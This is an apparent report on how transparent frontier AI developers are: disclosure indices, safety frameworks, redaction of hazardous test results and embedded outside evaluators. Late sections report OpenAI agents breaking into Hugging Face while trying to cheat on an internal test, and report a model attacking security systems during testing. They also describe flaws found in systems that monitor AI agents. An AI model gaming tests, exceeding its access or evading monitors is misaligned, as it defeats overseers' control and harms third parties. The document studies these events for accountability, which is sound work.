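Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models that the 2025 scores cover, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores don't directly assess the documents for a model like Astra.

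Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects society. Information about use would be particularly valuable for judging risk. Developers are in the best position to see how often people try to misuse a model, which no test before release can establish. Records of use could also show workers which of their tasks people already give to AI systems.

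Most companies published test results, but Wan and colleagues found that the companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

Unravelling explains these scores poorly. If it were happening, every company except the worst would be open, but the largest American developers scored in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. They think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

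The three most open companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, which is some sign of market pressure. Business customers can ask detailed questions and refuse to sign a contract without answers, so they may be closer to Milgrom's sceptical buyer than ordinary consumers are.

The index measures openness, and nobody has a comparable measure of safety, so it can't show whether safer companies disclose more. IBM's score of 95, for example, doesn't mean its models are the safest. The index and the California report, which found "systemic opacity", are also not wholly independent, because Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

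Companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, vary widely in how open they are about their practices. Two of them, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 on the index, while three others, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Anyone can download and test their models, but doing so does not reveal what tests the companies ran or how they judged the results.

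Disclosure is also poor for AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks over many steps. The AI Agent Index found that only four of 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model are not a good substitute, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

### What developers promise

A developer also chooses how firmly to commit in its safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study came from SaferAI, which works on AI risk management.

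Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
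| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores alone are weak evidence of bad practice. Nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry may score badly. The last column is stronger evidence, because at least one AI company had already made each of the commitments it includes. A company could score three times the median by copying its competitors' commitments. Governance has the largest gap, and it depends least on unsolved science. For example, the median score for having a senior risk officer was 0%, though a company can appoint one without a better test for deception.

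Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A reader who followed Milgrom would treat "may consider pausing" as no promise to pause. An innocent explanation is that a company can't sensibly specify its response to dangers nobody yet understands. But vague promises are also hard to break, which protects the company because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

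All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company treats a danger as acceptable once others have released similar models, the whole industry can lower its standards without any company appearing reckless.

Some commitments also seemed to weaken between versions. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible update or a retreat from the commitment. Even an explanation may not be enough for them to tell, as with Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold.

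The study's main limitation is that it scores written commitments, and a company might do more or less than it promises. Careful readers could also disagree about whether a sentence deserves 25% or 50%, although Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores so that others can check it.

### Lessons from tobacco, drugs and chemicals

Companies can also influence what evidence exists and whether people believe it. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall used the history of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to identify four practices that can obstruct information about risk. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

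| Practice | What it involves | How an AI developer might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Influencing what research takes place and how | Skip a test that might give an alarming result, or use a weak harness |
| Information visibility | Controlling who sees information, inside and outside the company | Leave a bad result out of the system card |
| Perceived credibility | Shaping how people interpret and trust evidence | Fund sympathetic experts or attack critics' competence |
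| Information acknowledgment | Avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk | Put off deciding whether a model has reached a threshold |

The tobacco industry is the best-known precedent. According to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), tobacco companies had data showing that their products were harmful, but concealed it and made fraudulent safety claims for about fifty years. Bommasani and colleagues note that litigation eventually exposed the information, after devastating harm to public health. They also conclude that transparency would not have been enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available.

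GlaxoSmithKline concealed two internal studies of its diabetes drug Avandia (Marinovic and Varas, 2016). When outside researchers published their own analysis in 2007, prescriptions and the company's share price fell sharply. In a milder example, some American factories achieved "paper reductions" in toxic chemical releases, meaning that the reported amounts fell but the actual releases did not.

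These cases show that companies in other industries obstructed information about risk and that AI developers could do the same, but not that AI developers have done so. Ezell and Bucknall describe opportunity and motive, writing that AI firms "often control" risk information and "may have incentives" to conceal or distort it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* likewise predicted that developers "will face similar incentive problems". The transparency index shows that companies withhold a great deal of information, but not that they are hiding evidence of danger.

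The comparison with tobacco is also weak in one respect, because tobacco companies denied that their products were dangerous, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have published warnings about their own models. Still, the lack of a proven case of concealment by a frontier developer is only mildly reassuring, since tobacco companies concealed the dangers of their products for longer than any frontier developer has existed.

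Ezell and Bucknall suggest seven kinds of remedy, including whistleblower protection and risk assessments by outsiders. "Mandating experimentation" would directly address the problem Dye identified, because a company that had to run a test could no longer pass off a bad result as a lack of evidence. "Expanding legal privileges" might let a company investigate a danger without creating documents that someone could use against it in court. That could encourage more honest research, but it could also help the company keep the results secret. The effect would depend largely on what the company still had to report.

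### The developers' reasons

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold details that would help attackers or competitors. In the 1986 paper *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye defines proprietary information as information whose release reduces the value of a company's future cash flows. A trade secret is an obvious example.

Such costs can prevent unravelling even if every company has evidence and every reader is suspicious. Suppose that to prove its safety a company must reveal secrets worth 1.2 points on the earlier scale. Companies at 4 and 5 still publish. A company at 3 would be left with 1.8 if it published, which is less than the 2 that customers would assume if it stayed silent. It therefore publishes nothing, even though its safety is average.

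Trade secrets plausibly explain why companies disclose so little about training data and computing power, which competitors want to know about. They explain other omissions poorly, because a rival would gain little from learning, for example, who at Google or Meta can veto a release.

Companies can sometimes profit from sharing information with competitors because it helps them coordinate, depending on the type of competition and information (Darrough, 1993). AI companies may benefit from sharing safety research, since an accident at one could bring stricter rules for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a way to share such information, but this doesn't inform the public. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that laboratories should keep some dangerous findings private and calls for better ways to distinguish such secrecy from "unjustified hoarding".

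Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so effort matters. But the work of preparing documents is a weaker excuse for the largest companies, because Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google and still scored much better.

Legal liability gives developers reasons both to disclose information and to withhold it. Disclosure can give opponents evidence for a lawsuit, which is a particular concern with training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, so another developer might reasonably hesitate to list the books it used. Concealment can also be expensive. Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into how it handled cars that accelerated unintentionally.

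Whether a company profits from concealing a bad result depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company would lose $100 million by publishing the result and would pay $1.2 billion if someone later exposed the concealment. If it cared only about money, it would conceal the result when it put the chance of exposure below about 8%. Bommasani and colleagues hope to make openness profitable. They argue that companies with strong safety practices could reduce their risk from lawsuits by publishing information that outsiders have verified.

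A company might also never run a test, so that it doesn't have to choose between disclosing the result and hiding it. That is a reason for regulators to be careful with penalties that apply only to companies that knew about a danger.

The industry's public position is that reporting should have clear limits. An issue brief on information sharing and incident reporting (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) calls for reporting mechanisms to be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". This is reasonable, because irrelevant reports can overwhelm regulators. But a narrow scope also suits companies that would rather not report, and it is most likely to exclude dangers that nobody anticipated.

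Developers have also published results that reflect badly on them. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol frequently attacked security systems during a test, and Anthropic raised its own estimate of catastrophic risk.

Some warnings harm a developer less than they appear to, because they also promote its product. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its highest level of hacking ability, it admitted a danger and also told potential customers that the model was extremely capable. The disclosure that Sol attacked security systems is better evidence of candour, because few customers would pay more for a model that does that. Even so, a published bad result shows only that the company was willing to release that one. To judge whether it withheld others, readers would also need to know which other tests it ran.

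## Capability details too dangerous to publish

A developer can have an honest reason to withhold a bad result. If its model gives correct advice on making a dangerous virus, the most convincing proof is the advice itself, and publishing it would give readers the same help the model would. But readers can't see what the developer has removed, so they can't tell a real safety reason from an excuse.

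### Three ways that true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his many types matter most for AI tests. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb is possible, others are more likely to succeed in building one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from, and a list of the ones that most worry experts shortens the search.

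Redaction, the removal of part of a document before release, works best against data hazards. A developer can report that its model passed a test on handling viruses and black out the questions and answers, but publishing the result still reveals that such a result is possible. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability for Astra, it said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with security experts. Attackers learned the same thing from the announcement. That seems a small drawback, because attackers almost certainly knew already that models were getting better at hacking, and defenders needed time to prepare.

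Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a developer redacts one stage of a weapons test, an attacker might similarly infer that the stage matters. To avoid this, the developer may have to remove harmless text as well, which leaves honest readers with even less information.

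Bostrom lists these harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of openness. His categories can show that a developer has a reason for secrecy, but not that the reason is strong enough in a particular case.

### The dispute over the bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to redact a scientific result failed. By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund the work, and the government asked its National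 Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers.

In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals publish the general findings and leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The editors of *Science* said their decision would depend heavily on whether the government produced a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, but the pause lasted about a year.

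Nobody produced a workable plan in time. In February the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu experts, who preferred full publication after a delay to partial publication, partly because a system for vetting readers would be hard to set up. In March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers. It now voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. It judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his final version to *Science*, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

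We know of no attack based on the papers, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was right, since such attacks would be rare anyway. The episode is more useful for showing how redaction works in practice. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, three months before the board's first recommendation, so the idea was already public and only the data could still be protected. The dispute then made the research famous. The plan to redact also relied on a system for sharing the details privately, and without one the choice was between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful to other scientists.

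### Why software flaws differ from pathogens

Computer security has a more settled approach. A researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker in private, waits for a fix and then publishes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines why this works and whether it would work for AI.

In their account, publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have found it anyway. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Publication helps defenders if they did not already have the knowledge, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if a solution exists that can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

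Most of these points favor publishing software flaws. Attackers may well find a flaw by themselves, so keeping it secret gives limited protection. The maker can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver it to users. The same points can weigh against publishing research on making a pathogen. Few attackers could make the discovery themselves, and a vaccine may take years or never arrive, as with HIV. But Shevlane and Dafoe say that publishing biological research may help defenders more if scientists can develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

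Shevlane and Dafoe developed their argument in response to a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version in case people used it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics who wanted full release also borrowed their arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison misled people, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does less for security than publishing software flaws, and that it makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

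Their framework covers only deliberate misuse, and they say that openness also has benefits outside security, such as holding laboratories accountable, so the framework can't settle by itself what belongs in a system card. It does suggest that different parts of the same test result need different treatment. A short delay is enough for the flaws Astra found in a browser, because the browser's maker could repair them, and after that the details would mostly help outsiders check OpenAI's claim. The instructions and tools that got Astra to find the flaws may need to stay secret much longer, because an attacker could reuse them on other programs.

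OpenAI applied a similar idea to the model itself. It planned to give a group of testers first access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, then expand access for defensive use. That gives defenders a head start, but its value depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before a model could find serious flaws unaided. A company that receives hundreds of reports at once may need more than a few weeks to fix the flaws.

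### When one optimist can decide for everyone

Suppose five organisations have the same hazardous finding, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each decides independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The finding stays secret only if all five decide correctly, which has a 59% chance, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With ten organisations, that rises to 65%.

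*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named this problem. When any one holder of a secret can release it, the most optimistic holder decides for all of them, and that holder's judgement is unusually likely to be mistaken. The paper recommends that each holder give weight to what the others think instead of acting alone. If the five organisations in the example published only when a majority agreed, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 41% to less than 1%.

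Shevlane and Dafoe similarly think researchers should set aside the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same research anyway, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The curse could also lead a developer to redact far too much, even if everyone involved were honest. Suppose that publishing a paragraph would do more good than harm, but any one of five security staff, lawyers and product managers can strike it out. If each has the same 10% error rate, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them removes it by mistake.

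These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but colleagues with the same information and employer often don't. If all five work for a company that would lose money from publication, their agreement to stay silent is much weaker evidence that silence is right.

### What developers leave out

Developers usually describe a dangerous ability in general terms, often with a score, and withhold the details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, summarises Astra's hacking ability in much the same words as the definition of the Critical threshold. Readers learn how serious the ability is but get no help in using it.

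Biology tests require more caution, because a good test question about a weapon may be hazardous. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework, separates tests that are already public from private tests of work that maps directly to harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. The report's risk labels also tell readers little without their definitions. Meta's "CB2" covers helping highly skilled people spread high-impact biological weapons, whereas Anthropic's "CB-2" covers novel chemical or biological weapons.

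Some of the evidence readers might want does not exist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish their results, risk violating national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. They often study harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, particularly on how states use AI.

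*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed study of what developers omit. It covers the chemical and biological tests in the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced all three models, but the cards were among the most detailed of their time. None of the cards gave an example question from its tests, a full account of how testers got the best performance out of the model, or the specific results that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

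Safety explains some omissions much better than others. The last column of this table is a rough judgement.

| Detail | What a reader could do with it | Could it help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Example test question | Judge how hard and how relevant the test is | Sometimes, but a redacted version is much safer |
| Full elicitation method | Judge whether a weak set-up hid an ability | Yes, it may show how to get the same help |
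| Points where the model failed | Judge how close the model is to succeeding | Yes, it may show which gaps to fill |
| Results that would disprove the conclusion | Hold the developer to its reasoning | Hardly |
| Scores of human experts | Judge whether the model's score is high | Hardly |

The Gemini system card compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six biology and chemistry tests but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test. Still, the added scores make the results look considerably more worrying, and nobody could use them to build a weapon.

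In the o3 system card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI disclosed that it had used an easier version of the test, with one correct answer per question. The test's creators later used their recommended version, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to show this difference, and OpenAI could have warned readers of that possibility without causing harm.

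Claude Opus 4's system card reported a score on a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or complicated planning, which matters a great deal when interpreting the score. Anthropic had good reason not to publish the whole test, but publishing one heavily redacted question would have helped.

When a developer withholds dangerous details from a report, it is better to show readers that something has been removed. The table of contents in one of Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk includes an entry called "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can see that an appendix is missing, though not what it was about. If Anthropic had deleted the entry and renumbered the rest, they would have had no reason to ask about it.

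### What a redaction does to a reader's judgement

Suppose that 20 of every 100 reports contain bad news about a model, and that developers redact half of all reports for honest safety reasons, whether the news is good or bad. That removes 10 reports with bad news and 40 with good news. Developers then redact 5 of the 10 remaining bad-news reports to hide the bad news.

Readers now face 55 redacted reports, of which 15 contain bad news, so a redaction raises the chance of bad news from 20% to about 27%. Readers can't tell which redactions are dishonest, so this modest increase makes them a little suspicious, unfairly, of the developers of the 40 reports without bad news. It doesn't make them nearly suspicious enough of the developers who redacted five reports dishonestly.

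An independent reviewer could check every redaction and certify only those made for safety. The five dishonest redactions would then disappear, leaving 50 redacted reports, 10 of them with bad news, so the chance that a redacted report contains bad news would stay at 20%. If the reviewer caught only four of the five, the chance would be about 22%.

| Reports redacted for safety | Chance that a redacted report contains bad news, with no reviewer | The same chance, if a reviewer certifies every redaction |
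|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 20% |
| 50% | 27% | 20% |
| 90% | 21% | 20% |

Dishonest redactions are hardest to notice when honest ones are common. The companies Dye described could likewise withhold evidence more easily when many of their competitors had none to publish. A redaction is a strong warning in the first row of the table, where few developers have an innocent reason for one, but means almost nothing in the last row. When developers redact out of habit, they make it easier for any one of them to hide something, even if most are honest.

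The 20% figure assumes that honest redactions are equally common in good and bad reports. This is doubtful, because a report on a model with a dangerous ability probably contains more hazardous detail. If developers honestly redacted 80% of the bad reports and 40% of the good ones, 16 of the 48 redacted reports, or 33%, would contain bad news even though nobody had hidden anything. A certified redaction can therefore still be a reason for concern.

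Certification also doesn't give readers the missing content. In the main example, dishonest developers and honest redactions together leave 15 of the 20 bad reports unreadable, and ten are still unreadable with a reviewer. The reviewer would help much more by also stating whether the hidden passage contains bad news. Readers would then know which ten reports to worry about without seeing the details. This may still create an idea hazard, but developers already accept that risk when they announce that a model has reached a capability threshold.

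### Disclosure in tiers

A developer can give different information to different recipients instead of publishing everything or keeping it all secret. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes two main groups of recipients. Government bodies would receive everything, including how the developer trained its models and what it plans to train next. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. A developer would have to contribute its own reports to see those of its competitors.

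These tiers protect trade secrets better than they contain dangerous information. In the biology example, only governments would receive the list of biological training data, which competitors would like to see. The larger group would receive the results of tests on whether a model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen, although an attacker would probably value those more. Kolt and colleagues require recipients to have strong information security, and they suggest that developers could restrict the most dangerous findings to particular parts of government. Each added recipient still increases the risk. If each organisation independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 33% with twenty.

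The public is not a named recipient in either group. It would have to trust that officials received accurate reports, understood them and acted on them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that governments may lack the capacity to do this. They also suggest removing the developer's name from some reports to experts and competitors, which could encourage candour but would make it harder for those readers to tell which company has a problem.

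In the United States, for example, the public can see little of how the government tests advanced AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the testing framework was still confidential in September. Neither the companies nor the government had to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra, which the public might not have known otherwise. The government could have published the standards for the tests without revealing what any model can do, and this would have let outsiders judge whether the standards were strict.

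### A standard for what to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a 28-item checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. The items include how many questions a test had, which safeguards were active and how well human experts did. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement about it without losing marks for the omission.

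The checklist also shows that a redacted document can still be informative. In an invented test question, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the change the question asks for and the steps of the answer. They leave the question's structure, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question is slightly harder than average. A reader can judge the level of the test from this without learning how to do anything dangerous.

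Another item is the score that would count as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose that score before running the test. In one example, a developer states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Publishing this threshold does not help an attacker, and setting it in advance makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret an awkward result.

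Reed and colleagues used the checklist to score the three system cards from 2025. At least one card fully or partly satisfied 16 of the 23 items they summarised, but the reporting on individual tests was much weaker. The best-reported tests in the Gemini card fully or partly satisfied only five of 19 applicable items. Developers could therefore improve their reporting considerably by copying each other, as they could with their safety frameworks. The scoring required some judgement, although the analysts discussed their disagreements and invited the companies to respond.

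A high score would show only that a developer had described its tests well. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use it to decide whether a model is safe. Experts could find the flaws in a well-described test, but most of the public would have to wait for them to do so.

The public also can't check an independent party's statement about details the public has not seen. At a minimum, readers need to know who made the statement, what that party saw and how it reached its view. Without that information, "An independent expert reviewed this section" may describe a month of testing or a quick reading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

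### Reasons for redactions

The easiest improvement is for developers to state why they withheld information. A developer could mark each gap as a security risk, a trade secret or a legal restriction, and give its approximate length. Readers would then know what kind of justification to assess, and a regulator could ask about categories that seemed overused. The categories sometimes overlap. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that information a company regards as a trade secret may also be relevant to a model's risk.

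However, a dishonest developer can label an embarrassing result a "security risk" as easily as it can black it out. In the earlier example, if developers used the same label for honest and dishonest redactions, labels alone would leave the chance of bad news at 27%.

An opinion piece in the Financial Express argues that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold. The published version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators explain whether redactions affect their conclusions, which would tell readers whether the missing passages matter. The paper also warns that redactions can remove the information readers need to examine a particular conclusion. Readers would then know that the evaluator stood by the conclusion,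 but not whether they would have agreed with it.

### Access for vetted readers

Some of those readers could see the full document under controlled conditions. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards that other industries already use, including supervised document rooms, temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and records of who opened which file. A developer can also let evaluators run deeper tests on the model through an interface, without giving them a copy. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably control the risk of leaks, although some of the more advanced technical tools are not yet efficient enough to use reliably at large scale.

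Vetted access would let specialists check elicitation methods and test questions that no developer should publish. This access has to be prepared in advance. In the bird flu dispute, scientists and officials tried to design a system while two finished papers were waiting to be published. A developer or regulator could avoid that problem by choosing the readers and agreeing on the rules before a test produces an alarming result.

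The choice of readers then becomes the main thing the public can't easily check. A developer that selects them can favour sympathetic experts, and a reader who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Non-disclosure agreements can also stop readers from explaining their objections. A partial solution is to admit several readers with different interests and let each publish a short verdict without hazardous details. If a biosecurity specialist, a government scientist and a critic of the company all found the same redactions justified, the public would have fairly good evidence that they were, without seeing the hidden text. If the readers disagreed, the public would at least know that the developer's conclusion was disputed.

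## Outside evaluators and insiders who speak up

Most people will never see the evidence behind a system card, so they have to rely on someone who has. That could be an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its practices, or an employee who decides to speak up. Both depend on the developer, which decides how much evaluators can see and employs the insiders who might speak.

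### Testing from outside and from inside

Outside evaluators have mostly worked remotely. The developer gives them access to a version of the model over the internet, usually shortly before release, and they test it on tasks and study its answers. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged for outside groups to test the model for deception, hacking ability and the ability to help with laboratory work, among other things. Remote testers can learn a lot about a model, but very little about what the developer's staff use it for, what it can access inside the company, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

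In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on an internal test. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the tests developers publish before a release may not reflect how the developers have used the model.

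Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for signs of scheming against their developers and wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, it is hard to see how a remote tester could have discovered that OpenAI's internal monitoring would fail.

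An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends combining all three sources so that evaluators can check each against the others. For example, a written policy might require staff to review every alert, the records might show that many alerts waited for days, and an engineer might be able to explain why. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks the staff matter most. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

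Working on site can also be more secure. Remote testers need login details that attackers can steal, and METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. Evaluators who use company laptops in a company office have less that attackers can steal, although they may overhear things the developer did not mean to share.

### The first embedded assessments

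METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR drew on this work in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. Each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR didn't need the companies' approval for the report itself, but it didn't mark every place where it had left out supporting context.

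The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because they needed to clarify questions and fill gaps in the evidence. They could not query the model involved or inspect infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

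Their report still gave the public a lot of detail. The evaluators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that a main motive was to understand how the test was scored. They also described their methods, the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions. However, their agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the project's scope and terms. The public got a detailed report partly because OpenAI chose not to use that right fully.

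A separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, between July 21 and August 11, was much less open. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary in October, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

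In both reviews of monitoring, one or two people found flaws within about three weeks that the developer had missed. This is good evidence that such reviews are worthwhile, but the number of flaws found is a poor indicator of how many remain.

Two reviewers who work separately could provide a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose the first finds 10 flaws and the second finds 8, including 4 of the first reviewer's 10. This suggests that the second reviewer catches about 40% of all flaws. If those 8 are about 40% of the total, there are probably about 20 flaws. The reviewers have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, more than 6 probably remain. Evaluators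 could publish these figures without describing the flaws.

### How much the public gets to read

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four levels of public reporting.

| What the evaluator publishes | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| A statement that a review took place | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Readers may assume that the developer passed |
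| A summary report | The scope, main findings, recommendations and limits on access | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and reasoning | More work, and a greater risk of exposing secrets |

The paper recommends a detailed report at least every three months. Before publication, the developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions in narrow categories. The evaluator would have the final say over everything else and would tell readers whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan for acting on the recommendations, or explain why it rejected them.

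A more cautious option is an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would treat a blocked report as very bad news, because the developer can't pretend to have no evidence when everybody knows a review took place. Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests that many real readers would not be suspicious enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that an exit clause might persuade more developers to take part, but prefers a guarantee that they can't block publication.

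### Verdicts and evidence

Anyone who reads only an evaluator's verdict has to trust the evaluator's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

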